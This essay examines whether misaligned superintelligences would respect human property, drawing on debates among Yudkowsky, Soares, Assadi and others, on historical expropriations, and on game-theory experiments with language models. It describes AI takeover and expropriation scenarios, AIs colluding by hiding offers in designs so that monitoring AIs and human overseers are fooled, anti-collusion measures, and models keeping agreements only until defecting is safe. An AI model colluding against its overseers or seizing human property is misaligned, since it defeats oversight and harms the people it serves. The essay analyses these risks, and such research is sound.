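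People who make this objection often mention horses. When Maxwell Tabarrok defended the value of human work in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter replied that "comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat." Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage at something after engines arrived, but there are far fewer of them now. So many people raised this point that Tabarrok (2025) wrote a second post about it, *What About The Horses?*

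Unlike horses, however, humans can own land and shares. Barnett stresses that the forecast is about wages and that humans could live well on dividends, government welfare or charity. Such people would be retirees in Hanson's sense. They would be safe only if AIs respected their property, and trade in human labor would no longer give AIs a reason to do so.

### Growing rich without a revolt

AIs might leave human property alone, even if humans couldn't stop them from taking it, because they would have easier ways to get rich. A very capable AI could earn a fortune through honest work and investment, while a revolt would be risky and would disrupt its own business. Humans would be too weak to threaten it, so it would gain little safety by killing them.

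How much AIs would gain by seizing human property depends on how much humans still own. If AIs had 99% of the world's wealth, taking the last 1% would make them about 1% richer. In an economy growing by 10% a year, they would gain as much by waiting five or six weeks. A revolt that interrupted growth for longer than that would at first leave them poorer than if they had not revolted. It might eventually make them richer, because growth can't create more land or sunlight, and a 1% share of those would be worth having for as long as the AIs existed.

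AIs also might not get rich. A company that thought an AI's wages were too high could train or copy another to do the same job for less. Competition could push AIs' wages down until they barely covered chips and electricity, just as it could push human wages below the price of food. Most income would then go to whoever owned the chips, factories and land. If those owners were human, they could live comfortably without working, but their AIs would have little property to protect and nearly the whole economy to gain. If humans owned 80% of everything, a successful revolt that destroyed nothing would make AIs five times as rich. AIs' fear of being expropriated next would have to be far stronger to protect humans at that stage than after most human wealth had passed to AIs.

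## Whether an agreement among AIs would leave humans out

AIs that need property law could still write laws that give humans nothing. Yudkowsky expects the 20 superintelligences in *AGI Ruin* to agree to an arrangement like this even if none of them is hostile to humans.

*AGI Ruin* also denies that humans could prevent such a deal by having AIs police one another. In its example, one AI checks another's designs for tiny machines. Even without a logical handshake, the designer could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman inspector would recognize the offer and approve the design, and the humans in charge would learn only that it had passed.

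Adam D'Angelo, who cofounded Quora and has sat on OpenAI's board, asked Yudkowsky on Twitter for the best arguments against a balance of power among AIs that would keep the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would form a "natural coalition that excludes mammals", so the balance of power would not include humans. D'Angelo compared the AIs to prosecutors and defense lawyers, who share a jargon and meet in court year after year. They could cooperate against the citizens they represent, yet the system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not easily exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they would not want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that building even one AI with such scruples is the alignment problem. Without such an AI, the coalition would have no practical reason to protect humans.

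Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version of the argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, which comes down to four claims:

1. Superintelligences can check one another's promises, or build another AI that they all trust.
2. Humans can neither check a superintelligence's promises nor make promises that it could check in the same way.
3. Humans have too little to offer or threaten for AIs to want them in the agreement.
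4. AIs can respect one another's property while taking what humans own.

The conclusion also requires that no powerful AI cares enough about humans to demand a share for them. That share could be very small. Yudkowsky told D'Angelo that an AI that put any noticeable value on human happiness could satisfy that preference by running copies of human minds on a computer the size of a basketball. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that wants even this.

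### The city ruled by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founding law puts ordinary mice in charge. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They also own most of the city's property, which the human residents must use for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, although nobody could predict what day they would revolt or what form the next government would take. The humans in the story represent superintelligences under human law, and the story is meant to show that people can foresee the end of an unstable arrangement without knowing how it will end.

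The prediction is convincing for mice, which cannot understand a contract or notice that someone has cheated them. Humans can do both, at least for simple contracts. The mice also lose their authority and property together, which does not always happen. British aristocrats lost most of their political power during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but many of their descendants still own large estates. A two-year-old can also inherit a company, even though any adult could outwit her.

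However, these examples depend on how humans feel about other humans. Every adult was once two years old, and most care about some child. A misaligned AI would have no such reason to protect a helpless owner. The story therefore shows that legal ownership alone is weak protection, but it doesn't show whether AIs would have other reasons to uphold ownership.

### Whether humans could take part

Suppose an AI offers to build a new AI together with humans, one that both sides can trust. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humans could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one. Some minds may be skilled enough to recognize every swindler, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that human minds are among them.

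Humans could ask an AI they already trusted to inspect the design. If that AI were loyal and as capable as the others, it could join the agreement and obtain a share for humans. But this would require its builders to have solved alignment for at least one superintelligence. A loyal AI that was much weaker than the others might miss a hidden flaw, just as humans would. It could still verify simpler promises that small programs can enforce, but not a superintelligence's promise to leave humans alone for a thousand years.

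Humans might also be able to get reliable help from AIs they do not fully trust. Peter McCluskey's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) discusses several measures against collusion proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler. Developers would use many different AIs to suggest answers and criticize one another's suggestions. Each AI would start every task without memories of earlier ones and would know only what the task required. An AI checking another's design might still find an offer to collude hidden in it, but could not easily tell whether humans had planted the offer as a test. McCluskey thinks the measures are affordable but that a typical developer would not bother with them. He gives them a 50% chance of working long enough for superintelligent advice to produce a more stable solution.

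AIs may find it much easier to check whether humans will keep an agreement than whether other AIs will, because they could predict a person's actions by studying the person's past behavior or training a model on it. Such predictions would be enough for some trades. Suppose an AI offers a company the design for a vaccine in exchange for a day of computing time. If the AI can foresee that the company will provide the computing time, it can hand over the design first, and the company never has to trust the AI. This works whenever the AI can finish its part before the humans begin theirs. It does not work for a promise never to seize human property, because the AI would have to keep that promise indefinitely.

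The claim that humans cannot take part is too strong for ordinary trade but plausible for the agreement that matters most. Even ordinary trade requires that the AI be unable to just take the computing time.

### What humans could offer or threaten

A party that cannot verify anything may still get a share if the others would lose more by leaving it out than by including it. Macaques at a temple in Bali, for example, steal tourists' glasses and phones and return them for food. Humans are far more capable than macaques, but giving up a snack costs a tourist less than buying a new phone.

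Suppose 20 AIs are dividing resources worth 1,000 units, and humans would settle for 10. If left out, humans would try to destroy things worth 200 units. The AIs do better by giving humans the 10 units if the attempt has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. But if the AIs could disarm humans using only 3 units, they would do that instead. Humans therefore cannot get more by threatening the AIs than the AIs would have to use to remove the threat.

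On AXRP, Assadi pointed out that weaker groups have often done a lot of damage in wars they lost. Filan added that the more valuable things AIs owned, the more humans could destroy, although AIs might also be much better at security. In an exchange with D'Angelo, Yudkowsky said that AIs would also not want humans to build other superintelligences, which would compete with them for resources. AIs might offer humans something in return for a reliable promise not to build them, but they could also take away humans' chips. D'Angelo argued that stopping humans from building them would be much easier than exterminating humans. If he is right, humans might survive, but they would lose one of their last means of bargaining.

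Humans have the most to bargain with now, while they own nearly all the chips, power plants and factories. An agreement they made today would have to bind AIs later, when the AIs no longer needed it. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described between a declining state and a rising one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes many small trades between humans and AIs instead of a single large promise, but humans can trade only while they have something to sell.

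### Unequal groups in human history

Both sides appeal to history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a much smarter and better organized agent typically reshapes the place it enters to suit itself, in ways the original inhabitants cannot undo. Assadi answers that even conquerors have seldom taken everything. These cases cannot give a reliable probability because each side chooses its own examples, but they show what protected weaker groups and what failed to.

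European colonization is the most worrying precedent for anyone who hopes that law among AIs will also cover humans. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, European governments and a few others agreed on rules for claiming African territory. They invited no African representatives. By 1914, when they went to war with one another, Europeans controlled almost the whole continent and had divided it with little fighting among themselves. They had done this without coming close to solving their coordination problems and without being able to inspect each other's minds. AIs might likewise need only modest coordination to divide what humans own, so humans could lose everything even if Assadi is right that AIs will continue to have trouble coordinating.

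Ethiopia was the main exception. It acquired rifles from rival European suppliers, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence. Competition among the stronger powers helped, but Ethiopia also had to win the battle. Humans could hope to play AIs off against one another in the same way only while humans could still make good use of what the AIs sold them.

Assadi's more hopeful cases involve conquered people who were useful to their rulers. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. Aztec royalty became Spanish nobility because, Assadi said, this made Mexico easier to govern. The Mongols planned to kill the people of China and use the land as pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Resistance could also change a ruler's policy. From 1848 to 1856, Governor-General Lord Dalhousie annexed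 several Indian states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, but the rebellion of 1857 led Britain to give up this policy. Superintelligences would not need local princes to govern for them, and they could not collect much tax from people whose labor was worth almost nothing. These cases are therefore most relevant to the years when AIs still depend on human workers and officials.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. He says Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest. The Cherokees did take up modern farming, and they adopted a government like that of the United States. But white settlers invaded their land, and Andrew Jackson's administration chose to expel the Cherokees. Assadi considers the expulsion irrational as well as unjust, because nations farther west learned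 not to trust the United States, which made later wars more costly.

The Cherokees had much of what Assadi hopes will protect humans. They could negotiate, they had treaties, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. That same year, Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery. Those citizens kept buying and selling land among themselves as before, and the winners' own property did not become noticeably less secure. Any trust the United States lost was mostly among other Native nations. American law similarly enforced contracts between free people for generations while treating enslaved people as property.

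This is strong evidence that a group can respect its members' property while robbing outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by noting that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen worries that the farmer is a thief. Assadi can predict restraint only if AIs think of humans as fellow owners or expect to be in the humans' position one day.

Even the policy that Assadi regards as economically rational would have taken most of the Cherokees' land, in what he called a semi-coerced sale. Filan also took the case as a warning that many AIs could be more dangerous than a few, because property rights are hard to restore once somebody breaks them. If each AI has only a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, the chance that at least one of 100 independent AIs does so is about 39%. Assadi suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers.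 Filan replied that the United States would have struggled to police its own president.

According to Assadi, Tasmania is the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the stronger side. Its inhabitants had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived, and they had very simple technology. Colonists killed many of them, and the government exiled most of the survivors in the 1830s. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. Assadi writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But in 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had made an agreement with the colony's governor and had kept their side of it. Their inability to enforce an agreement may have mattered more than any inability to make one.

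Assadi infers that expropriation is most likely when a powerful, separate society of AIs suddenly encounters humans. He expects AIs that develop gradually inside human institutions to treat humans more like Amazon treats the ice cream seller in his example. But a government protects the seller. Amazon would have to break the law to rob him, and it could not defeat the police and the army. His fellow citizens, many of whom also own small businesses, make that law. A coalition of superintelligences would have no government above it, so it is better compared to governments that could change the law to rob a minority. Some of these governments have done so, while others have refrained, as in Assadi's example of Alaska.

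### Ants, dogs and pigs

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) considers the comparison misleading because AIs will be able to talk to humans, while humans can't communicate with ants. She argues that humans don't refuse to trade with ants because ants are weak. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests away from crops and repair things in places too small for human hands. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Nobody can force ants to do this work, and humans don't buy it because they can't explain the job or the payment to ants, which may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes.

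Grace argues that humans and AIs could trade even if AIs have ideas humans cannot understand, because useful trade needs few shared ideas. For example, if people could tell the ants in their kitchen to move to the garden or die, both sides would gain.

Being able to communicate is not enough for trade, though. People would hire talking ants only if no machine could do the job with fewer resources, and if they could not breed ants that worked for less. Wolves could learn simple instructions and rewards, but humans bred dogs, which obey in return for food and affection, instead of continuing to bargain with wolves. Beekeepers take honey and often leave their bees cheaper sugar syrup. Grace accepts that AIs will eventually have less use for humans than humans would have for talking ants, but this may happen long after AIs become very powerful. Even then, it could be worth paying humans to get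 out of the way. But an AI would not pay them more than it would cost to remove them, so such deals would be a poor way for humans to keep the Earth.

Filan suggested on AXRP that advanced AIs might see humans as creatures that "only have joint stock corporations" and cannot understand anything better. Assadi answered that an ice cream seller does not understand how Amazon works either, but still takes part in the kinds of trade he does understand. Assadi thinks humans could do the same if they and the AIs started out in the same property system.

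Filan then asked about pigs, which in some sense understand that they do not want to die. Assadi first answered that animals do not follow any rule against killing, so humans have no shared rule to break. But Filan pointed out that Assadi's own argument does not depend on what the weaker party does. If AIs should spare humans because they fear what stronger AIs will do, humans should spare pigs because they fear what AIs will do. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about AIs that might one day judge their behavior. Filan noted that people who work on AI risk have, and most of them still eat meat.

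People who know the argument mostly do not act on it, which counts somewhat against Assadi. This is not a close test, though, because few of them expect AIs to copy how humans treat pigs. An AI that changed property law would have a more direct reason to worry, since later AIs might inherit the new law.

### One more step or many

Language lets humans coordinate in ways that no other animal can match. If AIs discovered something as far beyond language as language is beyond the signals of ants, humans might be unable to take part, however well they understood contracts. Assadi doubted that there will be another such leap, since communication may just improve gradually. He again cited Amazon and the ice cream seller. Filan thought this was a good argument that very few advances are such leaps but a bad argument that none remain, since humans were only the first species on Earth able to build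 a technological civilization.

Whether AIs have reason to protect humans depends heavily on how many leaps remain. If only one remains, the AIs that make it will never be overtaken, so they can safely restrict property rights to agents like themselves. If they expect more leaps, they may protect humans to set an example for the AIs that will one day overtake them. Filan therefore told Assadi that additional leaps would help his case.

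A calculation shows how strong this reason would be. Suppose today's leading AIs own 100 units and would gain 10 by robbing everyone who lacks their new ability. If another leap occurs, newer AIs may do the same to them. In the "strong example" columns, the newer AIs take everything if today's leaders robbed humans, and nothing if they did not. In the "weak example" columns, the newer AIs have a 90% chance of taking everything if today's leaders robbed humans, and an 80% chance if they did not. The table shows how many units today's leaders can expect to end up with.

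| Chance of another leap | Strong example: rob | Strong example: refrain | Weak example: rob | Weak example: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 20% | 88 | 100 | 90.2 | 84 |
| 50% | 55 | 100 | 60.5 | 60 |
| 80% | 22 | 100 | 30.8 | 36 |

A chance of about 9% is enough to make today's leaders refrain if the example is strong, but the chance must be about 53% if it is weak. Newer AIs would presumably decide based on their own future rather than out of gratitude, so the example may well be weak. It would be stronger if all AIs had come to expect that nobody's property is open to seizure.

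The argument also fails if AIs know which leap will be the last. The AIs that make that leap have nobody to fear, so they will rob everyone they have left behind, whatever earlier AIs did. AIs one leap earlier can foresee this, so they gain nothing by setting a good example, and the same reasoning applies to the AIs before them. Humans are safer if AIs always think that another leap is possible.

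Assadi does not need the leaps to continue forever, because he has another reason for the most advanced AIs to leave human property alone. Weaker AIs might still do useful work, and seeing humans robbed could make them stop working or demand higher wages. In an example of Filan's, the best AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. Suppose each percent of the workforce produces one unit a year, and that the best AIs could gain 5 units a year by taking human property. If the weaker AIs responded by cutting their work by more than an eighth, output would fall by more than 5 units, and the best AIs would be worse off if they bore that loss. Filan objected that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first. He added that small AIs may always be the cheapest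 way to do simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the best AIs would just have to replace the ones they killed.

If AIs can keep improving themselves, today's leading AIs may expect to keep up with every future advance. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan expected this to be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, but human brains did not evolve that way. Assadi said that upgrading humans only has to be practical enough for them to take part in whatever comes next, even if it is harder than upgrading AIs.

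### McCluskey's middle position

McCluskey wrote his post in reply to both *AGI Ruin* and Foresight Institute's hopes for voluntary cooperation. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between them but cannot tell which is closer to it, and he calls this "a fairly scary uncertainty". He thinks AIs will probably cooperate more with each other than with humans. They could exchange ideas as patterns in their networks instead of putting them into words, and they could negotiate permission to use a photograph within seconds. They might also hold each other to stricter standards, and refuse to deal with a human who once missed a deadline by five seconds.

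Humans in such a world might be comfortable but have little influence. McCluskey notes that cats are good at training people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. But people also discuss the benefits of spaying cats, which veterinarians make easy, and cats can't take part in that discussion. The Amish, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, do better. They can negotiate lower medical bills because their promises not to sue are more credible than those of the society around them, since the community reliably expels members who start lawsuits. Yet the Amish have given up forming large organizations and struggle to influence the rules they live under. They are thriving in North America but could not preserve their culture in Europe, so McCluskey considers their position fairly tenuous.

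McCluskey doubts that AIs of roughly human ability will be able to merge their goals as Yudkowsky expects. Evolution strongly favored humans who could model other humans, but developers will probably put less emphasis on that skill in AIs. Humans would then have an unknown amount of time before AIs acted as one, and during it they might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into the AIs' joint goal. McCluskey thinks this is quite possible but too hard to analyze to be reassuring.

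Bayesian Investor also raises a problem that would remain even if AIs never stole anything. Computers give off heat, and a large enough population of AIs would warm the Earth until it was hard for humans to live there. Existing property law does not settle whether this would violate anyone's rights, and the AIs might be the ones to decide. They might also set a land tax that productive AIs could easily pay but that would bankrupt humans without work, who could then lose everything they owned without any AI breaking the law.

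## What experiments on present AI agents show

Researchers can't experiment on superintelligences yet, so the closest they can get is to have today's language models play the games described above and see whether more capable models coordinate better. In a typical experiment, a program gives a model a written description of the rules and payoffs, prompts it for a move, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

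The results are hard to interpret because a model can cooperate for several reasons. Its developer may have trained it to be helpful and fair. It may be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, who often cooperate and recommend cooperation. Or it may have worked out that cooperating will earn it more points. Only this last reason would clearly carry over to misaligned superintelligences. They might have no trained concern for others, and further training could remove habits that came from human text. But an AI that cooperates because doing so serves its goals has a reason to continue for as long as that remains true, whatever those goals are.

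Experiments can partly separate these explanations for why models cooperate. If a model cooperates because it calculates its payoffs, it should change its moves when the payoffs change. Cooperation that comes from helpfulness training should be less common before that training than after it.

### Do better reasoners contribute less?

GovSim, a 2024 simulation, gave groups of language models a shared resource, such as a lake of fish, that recovers only if they don't take too much. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions. This suggested that better models might cooperate better. Two 2025 studies found nearly the opposite for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering.

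In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had language models play a four-player public goods game and a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each player either keeps its points or puts them into a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player that puts in 100 points gets back only 50 of them, so keeping everything is the dominant strategy, although all four would double their points if everyone contributed. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of each game.

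| | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on** | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

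GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison cannot show what caused the drop. But when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its contributions fell from 96% to 33%. Reasoning does not always have such a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed when extended thinking was on.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups earned less the more o1 agents they contained.

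Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a game in which players could punish one another. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members then divided it equally. In one of the groups, members could also spend a token to make another member lose three tokens or gain one.

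Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens a round, about as much as people did on average in a similar experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, averaging 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest. Even at the highest setting, each copy earned only 37 tokens a round, including the 20 that players received to spend on rewards and punishments. Each would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Contributions always add to the total, so the copies must have ended up below 40 because they punished each other.

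In a single round, a selfish player does best by keeping its points. Over many rounds, groups of these reasoning models earned far fewer points than they could have, so their selfishness was not a good strategy.

### Newer models

Models released since then have moved in different directions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-round games.

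Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. Both companies' models became more capable, so capability alone cannot explain these opposite trends. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did.

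The models differed much less in games where players mainly have to choose compatible moves. All 25 scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on a coordination scale from 0 to 1. This gives little evidence that coordination improves quickly with capability, though some of these games may be too simple to reveal a difference.

Larger models do not consistently cooperate more, even among models from the same laboratory. In a public goods game, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the two smallest Qwen3 models contributed everything in the final round, while one with 14 billion parameters contributed half and one with 32 billion contributed nothing. In the earlier Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose with size, from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion. Giving models more information doesn't reliably increase cooperation either.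 *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout contributed every time in a public goods game when given no record of earlier rounds, but about 70% of the time when given the last 80. Gemma 3 12B always contributed, however much of the record it was given.

The same model can cooperate in one experiment and defect in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told it and five other models to maximize their own points in four single-round social dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 and the other recent models nearly always defected, and those that reasoned at length did so no more consistently than those that did not. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The 2025 finding that reasoning makes models selfish therefore does not describe newer models well. Their behavior depends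 more on the goal their instructions give them and on whether they will meet the same player again.

### Habit or calculation

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that can show whether players contribute out of habit. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everything they have left with probability *p*. When each player contributes 20, each keeps 20. When nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Filling the fund is therefore better for the group only if *p* is above one half, and if *p* is zero, every contribution is wasted.

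Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind companies might deploy in large numbers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of them contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would pay better at each level of risk, but they still contributed about the same amount. When the instructions said that only a player's own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and a full share when it was high.

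The models also failed to adapt to their partners. When their five partners were scripted never to contribute, none of the models settled on contributing nothing, even though one player could not fill the fund alone. Six copies of one of these models usually look like skilled cooperators, because a habit of contributing an equal share produces the same moves as a good strategy whenever the risk is high.

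These were mostly cheap models, and Huynh and colleagues used versions of Qwen and Grok that do not reason at length. Some stronger models do respond to incentives. Affonso told the models that they would play ten rounds. The other player could not retaliate after the tenth, so defecting in that round was safe. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, which is how a calculating player would behave. An AI with conflicting goals that behaved this way would keep an agreement only until breaking it became safe.

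Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, and its written reasoning continued to mention fairness. Affonso could not rule out that it had failed to consider that the game was about to end. The model was hard to exploit, though, cooperating 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. The strongest models in this study played each condition only once, and only against simple fixed programs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), a separate experiment with a repeated game, found a similar pattern. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated on average 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with partners that tried to exploit them.

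It is less clear where models' tendency to cooperate comes from. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines Llama 3 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and estimates which move in the prisoner's dilemma the model favors at each layer. Before that training, the last layers almost completely favored cooperating. Afterward, the final layer shifted back toward defecting. In this model, the tendency to cooperate came from training to predict text, and training to follow instructions weakened it.

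Imitation is unlikely to explain everything, because developers train on much of the same text but their models differ greatly. The text may give most models a tendency to cooperate, which later training strengthens or weakens. Affonso's data cannot show which part of a developer's training causes these differences.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that predicting text could never teach a model to cooperate in the full sense. Cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests conflict, they say, and a model that predicts what people will do can describe their conflict accurately but gains and loses nothing by their choices.

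In their own experiment, 180 of the 540 agents had a reason to look after themselves. Each began with 50 units, took what it wanted from a shared store in each of eight rounds, paid 20 units a round, and went bankrupt if it ran out. To avoid bankruptcy, it needed to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units a round. Of 60 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 went bankrupt because they took slightly too little. Their restraint didn't help any other agent, because the simulation gave every agent whatever it asked for.

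Those agents seem to have followed the familiar story of a shared resource rather than the actual payoffs. But Downes and colleagues accept that their simulation contained no real dilemma and that the result may have other explanations. Bad arithmetic could be one. Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro did change their strategies when they could go bankrupt, though many of their agents went bankrupt too.

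### Models told to maximize their own points

Models' default generosity is weak evidence about how AIs with conflicting goals of their own would behave, because those AIs might not be generous by default. *CoopEval* is closer to that case, because its instructions gave each model a goal that conflicted with the others' goals during the game, and the models mostly pursued it. In the basic games, their written reasoning almost never mentioned trust or the common good.

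Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. With repetition, the same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how each new partner has behaved. With mediation, players can let a mediator move for them, following a rule everyone knows. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both use it, but defect for a player who uses it alone. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

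The contract is the clearest example of how such a device works. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. The models had to write the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves and vote on which to use.

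The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four dilemmas. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned the most. This method does not work for reputation.

| | Share of possible gain | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| **No device** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, including earlier partners' records** | 23% | – |
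| **Reputation, partner's own record only** | 32% | – |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of these devices can support full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. The models used reputation especially badly, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If more advanced AIs had the same weakness, they would depend more on enforceable contracts than on reputation.

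More capable models coordinated better once a device was available. With mediation, GPT-4o obtained 24% of the possible gain on average, while Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning at length, obtained 87%. GPT-4o sometimes identified handing its move to the mediator as the best choice, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The better models mostly gave selfish reasons for cooperating, so this result could carry over to misaligned AIs.

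But the experimenters supplied the devices and guaranteed that every mediator and contract would work as described. The results suggest that selfish AIs would make good use of courts or binding code, but they don't show that AIs could create these institutions. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find the better equilibrium even in the stag hunt, where neither player is tempted to cheat and both do best if both choose the riskier move.

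Large groups without such devices do badly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as short programs, some for selfish users and some for users who cared about the group. The programs could not communicate or tell one another apart. Simulated users in a population of 512 then copied whichever combination of model and attitude earned more.

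In a public goods game, the population ended up with 65% of the best possible result in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64, where 0% is the worst possible. When the players shared a resource that could run out, the figure fell from 91% in groups of four to 15% in groups of 64. Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups in every game. Part of the reason in the public goods game is that the game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player gets back half of what it puts in when there are four players and about 3% when there are 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

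However, selection does not always favor selfish agents. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that cooperative tendencies survived selection in populations of 12. Huynh and colleagues found that the result can depend on whom an agent competes with. In a population of six, all the agents played in one group, where whoever contributes less always keeps more, so selection favored the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that played in random groups of six, groups that filled the fund earned more than those that didn't. Selection in this larger population favored a model that contributed exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high.

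The groups in Willis and colleagues' experiment could not negotiate, inspect each other or sign agreements. They resemble anonymous users of a shared computer network more than the 20 superintelligences in *AGI Ruin*. But the experiment shows why a large population of AIs might need institutions, as the market-based view expects, even if each AI is good at pursuing its own goal.

### Reading another agent's program

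Two AIs that rely on each other's code must be able to predict what that code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability with 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was correct for 88% of the programs, and for 84% after Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models made more mistakes on programs that used random numbers.

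That accuracy would be enough to deter cheating when little is at stake, but not when an agent could gain a lot by cheating undetected. These 239 programs were also not written to hide a defection from a language model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write their own programs. Two agents played ten games of ten rounds each. Between games, each could read the program its opponent had just used and write a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

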